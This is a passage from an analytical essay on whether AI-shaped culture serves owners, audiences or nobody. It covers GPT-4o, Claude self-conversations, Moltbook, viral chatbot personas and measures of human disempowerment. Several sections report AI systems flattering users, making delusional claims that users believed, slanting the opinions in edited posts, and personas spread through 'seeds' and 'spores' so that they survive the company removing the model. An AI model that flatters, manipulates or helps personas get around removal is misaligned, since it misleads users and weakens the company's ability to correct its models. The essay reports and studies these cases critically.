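In a closer study three months later, Ibrahim and Girmay recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts from 3 to 28 April 2026, and compared accounts on opposite sides of three issues. At first glance, one side got fewer views per follower, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance appeared to be less than one in 10¹⁴⁰.

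That figure came from treating each hourly reading as new evidence. A video that was unpopular at noon is still unpopular at one o'clock, so counting it every hour makes one unpopular video look like many. When Ibrahim and Girmay counted each account once, the gap disappeared. Videos critical of Trump and videos supporting Palestinians drew more reactions per view than those from the other side. People whose posts get a passionate response may reasonably wonder why more people aren't seeing them.

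This study can rule out moderate or large suppression of the accounts it followed, but not a small effect. The accounts were chosen by hand, and too few of their videos were about ICE to test that complaint. The study also has no data from before January, so it can't show whether the new owners changed anything. If they wanted to use TikTok to help the president, they either had not started by April or were doing it too subtly for either study to detect. They may also have had no such wish, since an owner who paid for a very popular feed has good commercial reasons to leave it alone.

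### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

Duvenaud's main example of a culture that no one in particular wanted is the attachment many people formed to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model and found that it had become absurdly flattering. One user reported that it had described his plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and advised him to invest $30,000. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users. OpenAI undid the update, but GPT-4o remained warm and agreeable.

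In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Willison noted that ChatGPT users got no notice. GPT-4o and several other models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Many users were distraught. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes one who had lost GPT-4.5, withdrawn at the same time, and had received a single dry sentence from its replacement: "as pathetic as it sounds that was my only friend".

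OpenAI gave in almost immediately. Altman wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reports that the strength of people's feelings completely surprised the company.

A couple of weeks later, Duvenaud argued that OpenAI plainly hadn't planned to keep GPT-4o, and that a cultural force that had developed by accident led people to direct more of the economy's resources to it. But when Wiblin asked how this was an example of disempowerment, Duvenaud agreed that it wasn't one in itself, because people had wanted more GPT-4o and got it.

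His concession is right, and it largely refutes the claim that no one wanted the result. Users wanted it enough to protest. Altman's answer also benefited OpenAI, because he restored the model only to people who paid. The sums were probably modest, judging by later use. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o each day in early 2026, which it estimates at 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. At $20 a month, they would have paid OpenAI $24 million a year. OpenAI had claimed 800 million weekly users the previous autumn, and 0.1% of those would be 800,000 people paying $192 million a year. Even that is only about 1% of OpenAI's revenue, which the company put at over $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and many of these people would have kept paying without GPT-4o.

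OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to bring the model back, but not a strong one to keep it. The company may have cared more about its reputation in the week of a big launch.

It is harder to say whether GPT-4o's admirers benefited. They say they did, and one wrote on X that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". The model served this person well if her interests lie in getting what she wants or enjoys. If they lie in what she would want knowing all the facts, the answer depends partly on what such conversations do to people over time. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online since May 2023. The analysis found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who appeared to believe them. These cases show that a chatbot can harm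 a user who is delighted with it, though they are a small share of the conversations, which were not a random sample and were not all with GPT-4o.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, on 13 February. Users protested again. They complained that they lacked the same rapport with the newer GPT-5.2, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to detect possible health problems and to discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. This time usage figures supported the company's decision, since only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. But the share was low partly because OpenAI did not let free users choose the model. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

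The decision is evidence that the culture did not escape its owner's control. The users' attachment was unintended, and it disrupted OpenAI's plans for about six months. But OpenAI could always withdraw the model, and it did so again once fewer people were likely to complain. The users lost control, and some of them had come to depend on a model that the company could take away.

Duvenaud worries about a later stage, when people make fewer decisions and their wishes have less effect on which models survive. In this case, people made all the important decisions. Users complained, Altman answered them on Reddit, and OpenAI chose the date.

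## Evidence on culture passed between AI systems

People decided what happened to GPT-4o, but AI systems can also retell, choose and spread material mostly among themselves. Researchers have produced small examples of this in laboratories. A larger and much messier example comes from a social network for AI agents, programs that use a language model to act for their owners.

### Stories retold by machines

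In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave language models 20 human-written texts. A model was told to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, then passed the result to a fresh copy of itself with the same instruction, 50 times in a row. The researchers ran each combination of text, instruction and model five times, using six models, for a total of 1,800 chains. Software scored the texts for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

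To find out where the chains were heading, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* lies between −1 and 1, further retelling brings every text closer to the same value, *I* / (1 − *s*). They call this value an attractor, a term from Sperber's tradition, and measure its strength as 1 − *s*. As an invented example, suppose that for difficulty *I* is 8 and *s* is 0.2. A text that starts at 30 reaches 14 after fifty retellings and 10.8 after a hundred, approaching 10. A very simple text that starts at 2 also rises towards 10.

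Every combination of model, instruction and property had such a value. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because chains that forgot their starting text and wandered at random would also have a slope near zero and so count as having a strong attractor. The toxicity result is more convincing because the scores themselves quickly clustered around zero. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Looser instructions had stronger effects, and positivity hardly changed when models only rephrased.

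Companies train their models to avoid rude language, so the fall in toxicity over fifty rounds of copying looks like a lasting effect of the companies' choice. Perez and colleagues checked this by comparing two models with versions that had not gone through the final stage of training. That stage pulled toxicity more strongly toward its final level but barely changed the level itself, perhaps because the companies had already filtered the text their models learned from. It also made stories end up shorter and harder to read. Perez and colleagues suggest this may reflect what people prefer, though it isn't obvious why readers would want harder stories.

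The experiment did not have people retell the stories for comparison, so it can't show that AI systems changed them in ways people would not have. Knowing how the stories changed is also not enough to tell who benefits. For example, politer text suits a reader who dislikes insults, but not a tenant who needs an accurate record of what her landlord shouted at her.

Even a single AI rewrite can change the opinion a person appears to hold. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested a model asked to improve people's posts on controversial topics, and found that its edits made the posts more favourable on every topic except atheism. When asked about atheism directly, models gave positive opinions, but their edits tended to shift posts against it, so their answers would not have predicted the change. Adding increasingly conservative wording before the request weakened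 and eventually reversed the shift in favour of abortion. Whoever writes the standing instructions for a popular writing tool may therefore be able to move many people's posts in the same direction.

### Machines choosing what machines wrote

The argument for drift also assumes that machines favour different cultural variants from the ones people favour. Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Kulveit, tested something close to this in *AI–AI bias* (2025). They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then saw a human and an AI description of the same thing, presented as two items, and chose which item to recommend. Human judges made similar choices without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the AI description.

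| Description | Models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products, written by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, written by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, written by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, written by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, written by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap for products is very large, but the gap for films is small or absent. The study had only 13 human judges, all research assistants, and six of them judged each type of item. They could also say they had no preference, so the 36% doesn't mean they chose the human advertisement the other 64% of the time. Some models often picked whichever description came first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which keeps the order from creating a false preference but can hide part of a real one. The models are also several generations behind today's.

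The models were not told which text came from a machine, so their preference may have little to do with recognising AI authorship, as Yu (2025) pointed out in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) supports this point. It reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.8 to 4.6, and the analysis would very probably have detected a difference of five points. The models seem to share a preference for a certain kind of prose, which can be explained without a bias towards AI authorship itself.

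Because different companies' assistants share a taste, sellers need only one well-tuned description to appeal to them all. Suppose a potter sells mugs on a website where most shoppers let an assistant choose. She writes a charming description, but the assistants prefer a rival's AI-written one, so she starts paying for AI descriptions too. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax". Once every potter pays it, none has an advantage, and the company that sells the writing tool collects from them all. Ines was in the same position when she sold computing power to both rival video platforms.

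Shoppers lost nothing in the experiment because both descriptions were of the same product. They might lose out in a real shop if a worse mug beat a better one because its description was smoother.

### Conversations that end in "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the new model's behaviour, describes conversations between two copies of the model. Researchers told the copies little more than that they were free to do as they pleased. In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to profuse thanks, cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

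Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a role or a task, sometimes a harmful one. So a company can build a model and pay to run it without anticipating where its conversations will go.

Some models from other companies also reach this state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached the spiritual stage in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which stage each conversation had reached, which is a slight weakness because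 it was one of the models tested, but a separate analysis of the wording also distinguished the two groups.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, first had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics and found that each ended up with its own recognisable manner. When they paired different models, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Anthropic's shareholders do not obviously gain anything when a competitor's model starts to sound like Claude.

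Somebody may care which way the opinions of AI systems move. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) separates three influences on the opinions models come to share: the model's default view, its tendency to accept any statement it is given, and the view of the agent that spoke first. A company can change the default view, and anyone who starts a conversation can choose which view is expressed first.

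Claude is the most obvious beneficiary of spiritual bliss, if it can benefit from anything. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, the model described them as joyful, on the assumption that it experiences something. But a model might describe many other conversations that way too. When the researchers let the copies end their conversations, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part, which suggests they weren't seeking it. They may have stopped because the conversation had reached a polite place to end.

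People might also benefit. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations before dangerous requests and found that the models then gave safe answers more often, especially after conversations that had ended in bliss. However, the blissful conversations came mostly from different models than the others did. With DeepSeek's model, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less successful, so the spiritual content may matter very little.

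These conversations also pass nothing on to later ones. The next pair of copies starts again from "Hello" and reaches a similar state because the models have similar tendencies, much as the jukeboxes in Tooby and Cosmides's example all play the same tune without copying one another. The state could become a tradition if later models learned it from published transcripts. For now, Anthropic hosts its conversations, pays for them, learns something from them and can end them at any time.

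### Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion based on crustaceans, called Crustafarianism, and to be declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it the "very early stages of the singularity".

Humans were probably behind much of this. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used posting times to distinguish agents running by themselves from those that somebody keeps prompting. Agents on Moltbook run on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests human prompting. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six ideas that had attracted public attention, including the religion and the attacks on humanity,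 and found that none had clearly started with an agent running by itself.

The percentages are rough, because an agent that decides each time it wakes whether it has anything to post will also look irregular, even if nobody prompts it. Li's main check on the method was a shutdown of about 44 hours after a security breach, but his accounts of what followed conflict. He writes in one place that agents prompted by humans came back first because owners had to log their agents in again, and in another that self-running agents resumed first because they didn't need that help.

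The timing of posts also doesn't reveal the most ordinary form of human influence. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write text files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that posts exactly every four hours can still be repeating what its owner wrote earlier. But *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that their behaviour matched their declared personalities only weakly. They responded strongly to approval from other agents and adopted the norms of the communities they posted in. Owners seem to have had more influence over how their agents started out than over how their behaviour developed.

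Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, have the best evidence on that direction, drawn from 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June. They measured how far agents' writing was from the most similar posts on Reddit, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents averaged 0.47, while Reddit users scored 0.43 against one another. An agent's distance grew by about 0.0009 a week. If that continued, the gap between agents and people would roughly double in a year.

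But part of the change may have happened on Reddit, and the measure responds to topic, length and phrasing as well as ideas, so agents discussing their own memory settings will register as some distance from people discussing football. A physics journal is also far from Reddit, but that doesn't mean physics has drifted from human interests.

Some owners wanted their agents to write differently from people. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners, and those whose agents wrote least like people tended to treat Moltbook as a new world to explore. Others wanted fresh ideas about investments, or upvotes. One didn't much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned approval and nobody flagged it as spam. In a survey of 53 owners, 50 had changed their agent's setup, but the survey covered only owners whose agents stood out from the rest, and they may put more effort into their agents than most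 owners do.

More money was at stake in cryptocurrency. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) classifies 64.1% of its posts as related to cryptocurrency, and more than 50,000 posts showed signs of "pump and dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up a coin and sell it to latecomers. Li mentions one coin whose price rose by 1,800% on excitement about conscious machines. People who sold near the top gained at the expense of those who bought then. Most of the network's content may therefore have been aimed, directly or indirectly, at getting people's money.

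The agents' owners paid for the models, so AI companies probably earned something from every post. The people who built the site sold it to Meta on 10 March. The shutdown showed that they could also stop all activity on the site. Li's figures suggest that many owners lost interest, since three quarters of the agents that seemed to run on their own in the early data posted nothing in the rest of the fourteen days he studied.

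### Personas that travel through people

Sydney, the hostile Bing persona, spread through users' posts and news stories as well as through models. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an early example of a cultural strain that spreads because machines can easily represent and reproduce it. They say the harm has been small so far.

Sahoo goes further and writes that the AI training loop, rather than humans, spread Sydney. His own account contradicts this. People coaxed the persona out of the chatbot, shared the results because they were funny or alarming, and published them in newspapers. Models did part of the copying, but Sydney probably would not have spread beyond Microsoft's servers if people had found it boring.

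Microsoft hosted the original Sydney and paid to run it, and got a good deal of attention, much of it unwelcome. Newspapers got a story that people wanted to read. Owners who dislike a machine-friendly variant can suppress it in their own products, and companies now usually adjust the models they offer to customers to keep the Sydney persona from appearing. They have less control over models they have given away. Meta published Llama 3.1, which easily takes on Sydney's manner, for anyone to download, and it can't recall the copies.

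Adele Lopez described a more troubling case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay she posted on LessWrong in September 2025. She found many people online who believed they had awakened a being inside their chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The personas shared a vocabulary of spirals, recursion and mysterious symbols. Their users posted what Lopez calls "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", texts meant to revive a particular persona elsewhere. Some users copied and pasted messages between chatbots.

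Lopez calls the personas parasitic because they seem to get people to work at spreading them. This resembles Kulveit's prediction that successful variants will persuade people to use their resources for further copying. Here, people mostly gave their time, along with subscription fees. But Lopez worked from public posts, so she could not know how many people tried a seed and soon forgot about it, or what the devoted users would otherwise have done with their time.

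Spirals also filled some of Anthropic's transcripts, although the personas had appeared in another company's models. The similarity does not necessarily mean that the personas spread between the two companies' models, because both learned from much of the same human writing, which includes plenty of spirals and mysticism.

OpenAI hosted most of these personas and earned money when their users subscribed. Many users reported friendship or a sense of purpose, though some might have dropped their persona if they had learned how similar it was to everyone else's. OpenAI could remove the model, but the spores were meant to get around that. Users could also stop talking to their personas, but often didn't want to.

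These personas still depended partly on human hosts. A user who could no longer afford his subscription might stop copying, but a post he had already written would stay online, where other people or models could find it.

### Whether an off switch settles the matter

A sceptic can object that humans own and pay for the computers all of this runs on. Anthropic can end a conversation, Moltbook's operators took the site offline, and an agent stops posting if its owner cancels the account. If machine-to-machine culture were useless or harmful, people would presumably stop paying for it.

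The objection is right about control, but the tabloid's proprietor also controlled his paper while its campaign halved the value of his land. Payment is better evidence of a benefit than the off switch, because people seldom keep buying something that does nothing for them. But they often get other things along with what they pay for. A woman who pays for an agent to answer her email may never read what it posts on Moltbook, so her subscription shows only that she values having her email answered.

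The bill puts some limit on how far such a culture can go. If the agent's nightly posting began to cost her more than the email was worth, she would probably look into it. This protection works best when the cost is large, the person paying can stop the posting, and stopping it hurts nobody but the machine. An agent that posts for a fraction of a penny, or talks strangers into buying a worthless coin, could carry on for a long time without its owner minding.

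Being able to stop using AI protects people least when stopping alone puts them at a disadvantage. For example, a potter can cancel her AI subscription at any time, but shoppers' AI assistants will soon be recommending someone else's mugs.

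## How to tell the rival accounts apart

The case of the potter who pays for AI descriptions fits every account of whom culture serves. The company that sells her the writing tool makes money from her, as the Frankfurt School would expect. Her competitors force her to buy it, as Marx would expect. AI assistants favour text written by other AI systems, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. The shoppers may also be happy with their mugs. To choose between the accounts, we need cases where their predictions differ.

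The Frankfurt School gives the owners' account. Marx and his successors give the system account, in which competition constrains the owners but they still gain. Kulveit and colleagues give the drift account, in which even the owners lose. The audience account is the usual commercial defence that people mostly get what they want, because a company that stops supplying it loses its audience.

| Observation | Owners' account | System account | Drift account | Audience account |
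|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does content change when ownership does? | Yes, to suit the new owner | Little, if the new owner faces the same competition | Less and less | Only if the audience wants it to |
| Can owners who object reverse a trend, and at what cost? | Yes, cheaply | At a high cost alone, but cheaply together | Eventually not, even together | Only by losing audience |
| Do variants persist that lower both profit and owners' welfare? | No | Rarely, because firms that keep them fail | Yes, for years | Only if audiences love them |
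| Does ease of machine copying predict spread, with human appeal and revenue held fixed? | No | No | Yes, more so as machines do more copying | No |
| Do machine audiences outweigh human ones? | Only if owners want it | Wherever it pays | Yes, whether or not it pays | No |

### Making the observations

Many changes of ownership would do little to distinguish the owners' account from the system account. Adorno and Horkheimer thought that large companies had much the same interests, so they would have expected a studio's films to stay the same if one company sold the studio to another. A platform that becomes a charity loses its private owners and also stops having to compete for profit, so a change in its content would fit both accounts.

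The most useful case is a buyer who has unusual tastes but, like most buyers, has debts to repay. Suppose a woman who despises celebrity gossip borrows money to buy a gossip site. If the gossip is gone a year later and the site is doing well, the owners' account looks better. If she kept the gossip because she couldn't repay the loan without it, the system account looks better. The evidence from X, TikTok and Grok is too mixed to show which account is right.

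Researchers could measure the cost of reversing a trend by comparing what an owner loses by acting alone with what owners lose when they all have to act at once. Suppose a video platform stops playing the next clip automatically and loses 10% of its revenue. If a law makes every platform do the same and each loses only 1%, most of the original loss came from viewers moving to competitors. If each still loses 10%, viewers probably liked the feature and are watching less, which supports the audience account.

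Companies often keep unprofitable products for a while because they hope to fix them. The third observation should therefore cover only variants that owners have known to be harmful and have tried to stop for at least two years. Researchers would also have to check whether other owners gain. Fraudulent AI-generated music may hurt a streaming service, for example, but it pays the uploader.

Counting machine readers is easy, but the count doesn't show how much they influence what people write. Even if a thousand bots download a page about sourdough, its author may decide what to write next based on comments from the three people who bake the bread. It would be more informative to see whose reactions authors follow when human and machine audiences disagree. The potter, who liked her own description but replaced it to suit the assistants, was writing for machines even though a person would drink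 from the mug.

### A study of 1,000 variants

The fourth observation needs a statistical study. The one described here is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

Researchers choose 1,000 jokes, recipes, slogans and chatbot personas that all appeared in the same month. A year later, they count how many copies of each exist. They also measure three things that might explain the differences:

- Approval is the share of people on a panel who, a month after seeing the variant, are glad they saw it.
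- Revenue is what owners earn each time someone sees it. Total revenue wouldn't do, because it goes up automatically when a variant spreads.
- Ease of machine copying is how much of the variant survives fifty retellings by AI systems, as in the telephone-game experiment by Perez and colleagues.

The researchers put every measure on the same scale, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above it. They then fit the equation

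spread = *p* × approval + *r* × revenue + *c* × copying + error

The coefficient *c* measures how much further a variant spreads if it is one standard deviation easier for machines to copy, holding constant how much people like it and how much it earns. The accounts predict different coefficients.

| Account | Approval (*p*) | Revenue (*r*) | Machine copying (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' | Small | Large | Near zero |
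| System | Small | Large | Near zero |
| Drift | Falling over time | Falling over time | Positive and rising |
| Audience | Large | Small | Near zero |

The study can't distinguish the owners' account from the system account, because profitable variants spread under both. Telling them apart requires evidence about what happens when an owner objects to one. The study also can't separate the effect of approval from that of revenue if people always pay for what they like. The most useful variants to study are therefore those where the two differ, such as fan fiction, which readers love and nobody sells, and clickbait, which earns money from people who regret reading it.

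Suppose the first study finds that *p* is 0.5, *r* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. A chatbot persona that claims to be a prophet scores −1 for approval, 0 for revenue and 2 for copying. Its predicted spread is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.3

so it does somewhat worse than average. If a repeat study some years later finds 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the same persona has a predicted spread of −0.2 + 0 + 1.0 = 0.8. It would now do much better than average, although people like it no more than before and it earns nobody any extra money.

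A thousand variants are enough to detect fairly small effects. If the three measures explain 40% of the differences in spread and are not strongly related to one another, the margin of error on each coefficient is about 0.05, so a *c* of 0.1 would be clearly above zero.

The researchers would still have to control for revenue. Suppose that only revenue matters, with a coefficient of 0.4, but variants that machines copy easily tend to earn more because they are cheap to make. If ease of copying and revenue have a correlation of 0.5, researchers who left out revenue would estimate *c* at 0.2 when its true value is zero.

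Fame can also make a persona easier for later models to imitate, as may have happened with Sydney, so a variant might be easy to copy because it spread. The researchers should therefore measure ease of copying with models trained before the variant appeared. Better still, they could run an experiment. They could write two versions of a recipe that people like equally, one easier for AI systems to reproduce, and release each version in half of a large set of online groups.

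Even a large *c* would not show that anyone was worse off. Clear instructions for treating a burn might spread because machines copy them accurately, and everyone would benefit. The researchers would need a second study to compare how people fare after adopting the variants that machines spread most with how similar people fare who never saw them. It would have to include owners. Since people's tastes may have adapted to the culture around them, it should measure sleep, health and friendships as well as satisfaction.

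Researchers can run the first study now, before machines dominate culture. If ease of machine copying matters more as machines do more of the copying, *c* should already be higher for product descriptions, which AI systems often rewrite and recommend, than for playground games, which children mostly learn from one another.

### Indexes that measure influence

The most detailed index so far is the Cultural Human Influence Index, which Sahoo proposed in June 2026. His comparison of the time people spend with other people and with AI is one of its four parts. The index gives a country or region a score between 0 and 1:

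index = *w*ₚ*π*ₚ + *w*ₛ*π*ₛ + *w*ᵣ*π*ᵣ + *w*ₐ*π*ₐ

Each *π* is a score for one part of culture, and each *w* is that part's weight. Assemblies of randomly chosen citizens would set the weights, which add up to 1.

The production score, *π*ₚ, is the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans. The selection score, *π*ₛ, is the share of curation decisions that a human meaningfully oversees, with more weight for channels that reach more people. The participation score, *π*ᵣ, is the share of social time spent with other people. The diversity score, *π*ₐ, compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture in the same place, and can't exceed 1.

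In an invented example, a region scores 0.8 for production, 0.3 for selection, 0.9 for participation and 0.8 for diversity. With equal weights, its index is 0.7. Then the owner of its largest video platform replaces the recommender with editors loyal to him, who hide every story about his tax affairs. If the selection score rises to 0.7, the index rises to 0.8. Humans have more influence over the region's culture, but the owner holds most of that influence, and viewers may be worse off.

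The diversity score can also improve because human culture becomes more uniform. Sahoo measures variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when works are spread more evenly across many languages, styles and values. If AI-made culture scores 2 and human culture scores 4, the diversity score is 0.5. If human culture then falls to 2.5, the diversity score rises to 0.8, although AI-made culture is no more varied than before. Sahoo recognises this problem and says assemblies would have to adjust the minimum acceptable score.

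A government using the index would review AI companies when any of the four scores fell by more than a set amount within twelve months. This rule can miss a gradual decline. If the limit were five points out of a hundred, a score could fall four points a year for a decade, from 90 to 50, without triggering that review. Sahoo also allows for fixed warning levels, which could catch such a decline if an assembly chose them well. He has not calculated the index for any country, so nobody knows whether it is falling anywhere.

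Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer another way to measure influence in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND. They look at decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. Suppose five newspaper editors choose the front page by majority vote. Any three can decide, so there are ten smallest decisive coalitions, all human. If the publisher replaces two editors with AI systems, only one of the ten is still all human. Counting votes would miss an AI system that chose which stories reached the editors, which Moon and Boudreaux treat as a separate way for people to lose influence.

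Their model has an end state in which one smallest coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a single human owner or a single AI system. To tell power concentration from the loss of all human influence, researchers would therefore have to look at who is in the coalition. This would show who decides, but not who benefits. Moon and Boudreaux say there are no widely accepted measures of this loss of human influence.

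Other trackers have the same limitation. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Duvenaud's 80,000 Hours interview mentions a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much agency people are losing. Both could provide early warning, but a rise in AI's influence doesn't show whether people are worse off.

It may not even show that they have lost influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that programmers who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost power. The post suggests checking whether human overseers are rubber-stamping AI decisions by sending them examples they ought to reject. A company could try this on its founder by adding to her weekly report a recommendation that plainly contradicts her stated wishes. If she approves it, she has less control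 than she thinks. One commenter warned that these tests miss other failures, such as an overseer who notices a problem but stays quiet for fear of legal trouble.

One index does include a stated alternative. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures a person's loss as

loss = value attainable without the AI − value expected with it

and judges both by the goals the person had at the start. Suppose a man who wants to save for a house could put aside £20,000 on his own. If he can expect to save only £15,000 when he follows an AI adviser, his loss is £5,000. With a better adviser he might save £26,000, and the loss would be −£6,000, which is a gain. This is much closer to measuring benefit. But the paper leaves out cases in which the adviser changes what he wants, and the drift account depends heavily on such cases.

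### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't match her values. They can rarely tell all this from a conversation, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, if a user asks whether her boyfriend is a narcissist and Claude confidently says yes after hearing only her side, she may come to believe something false. If Claude also writes the message that ends the relationship, she may send something she doesn't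 mean.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the severe problems, but it appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of these problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

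Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to come back and tell Claude.

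The figures are also imprecise. An AI model rated the conversations on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test, since a rating of "moderate" is within one level of everything except "none". The study covers one company's assistant. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what happened to a user over several months.

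Users' ratings are the most useful result for comparing the accounts. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their values received a lower share than average, probably because some of those users had already noticed the harm. The high ratings support the audience account if people's interests lie in getting what they like at the time, but not if they lie in what people would want if they knew the facts.

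Ratings like these can affect later models, because companies use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores an assistant's possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts likely to produce disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest made little difference to how many were disempowering, so on this test Anthropic's training method neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it. The company may still be able to correct the problem in other ways, and it could at least measure it.

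In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The increase is therefore weak evidence of drift. The study also doesn't measure whether people's lives go well. As the researchers point out, someone can see her situation clearly and act on her values, yet still lack the close friendships she wants.

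Research that follows people over time helps a little. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people used a flattering AI while others used a neutral or challenging one. Those who used the flattering AI came to find dealing with other people harder and less rewarding, but the effect on their emotional well-being was no different. A hedonist might conclude that the flattering AI did no harm, at least so far, while someone who thinks friendship matters in itself would be more worried.

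People who use chatbots every day tend to say they benefit, which is evidence for the audience account. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently linked their continued use to feeling more capable of acting for themselves. But the study left out people who had tried a chatbot and given it up, and several of the researchers work for Google, which makes chatbots. Feeling more capable is also hard to interpret, because Sharma and colleagues found that people can approve of conversations that mislead them.

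### Whether any result could refute the drift account

Meta's profits fit all four accounts. Its owners are getting rich, as the owners' account and the system account predict. Its users keep coming back, as the audience account predicts. Someone who holds the drift account can say the harm to owners hasn't arrived yet. Duvenaud thinks a long comfortable period may come first, and Sahoo thinks people may never notice a cultural loss. If both are right, people's comfort and satisfaction aren't evidence against drift.

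*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a forum post about a different argument for AI catastrophe, calls a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts what future superintelligent systems will do but nothing testable about earlier ones. This is a reasonable standard, and drift can meet it because its defenders describe a mechanism as well as a final loss. They argue that machine copying weakens the connection between what spreads and what is good for people. That should have effects long before owners lose their fortunes.

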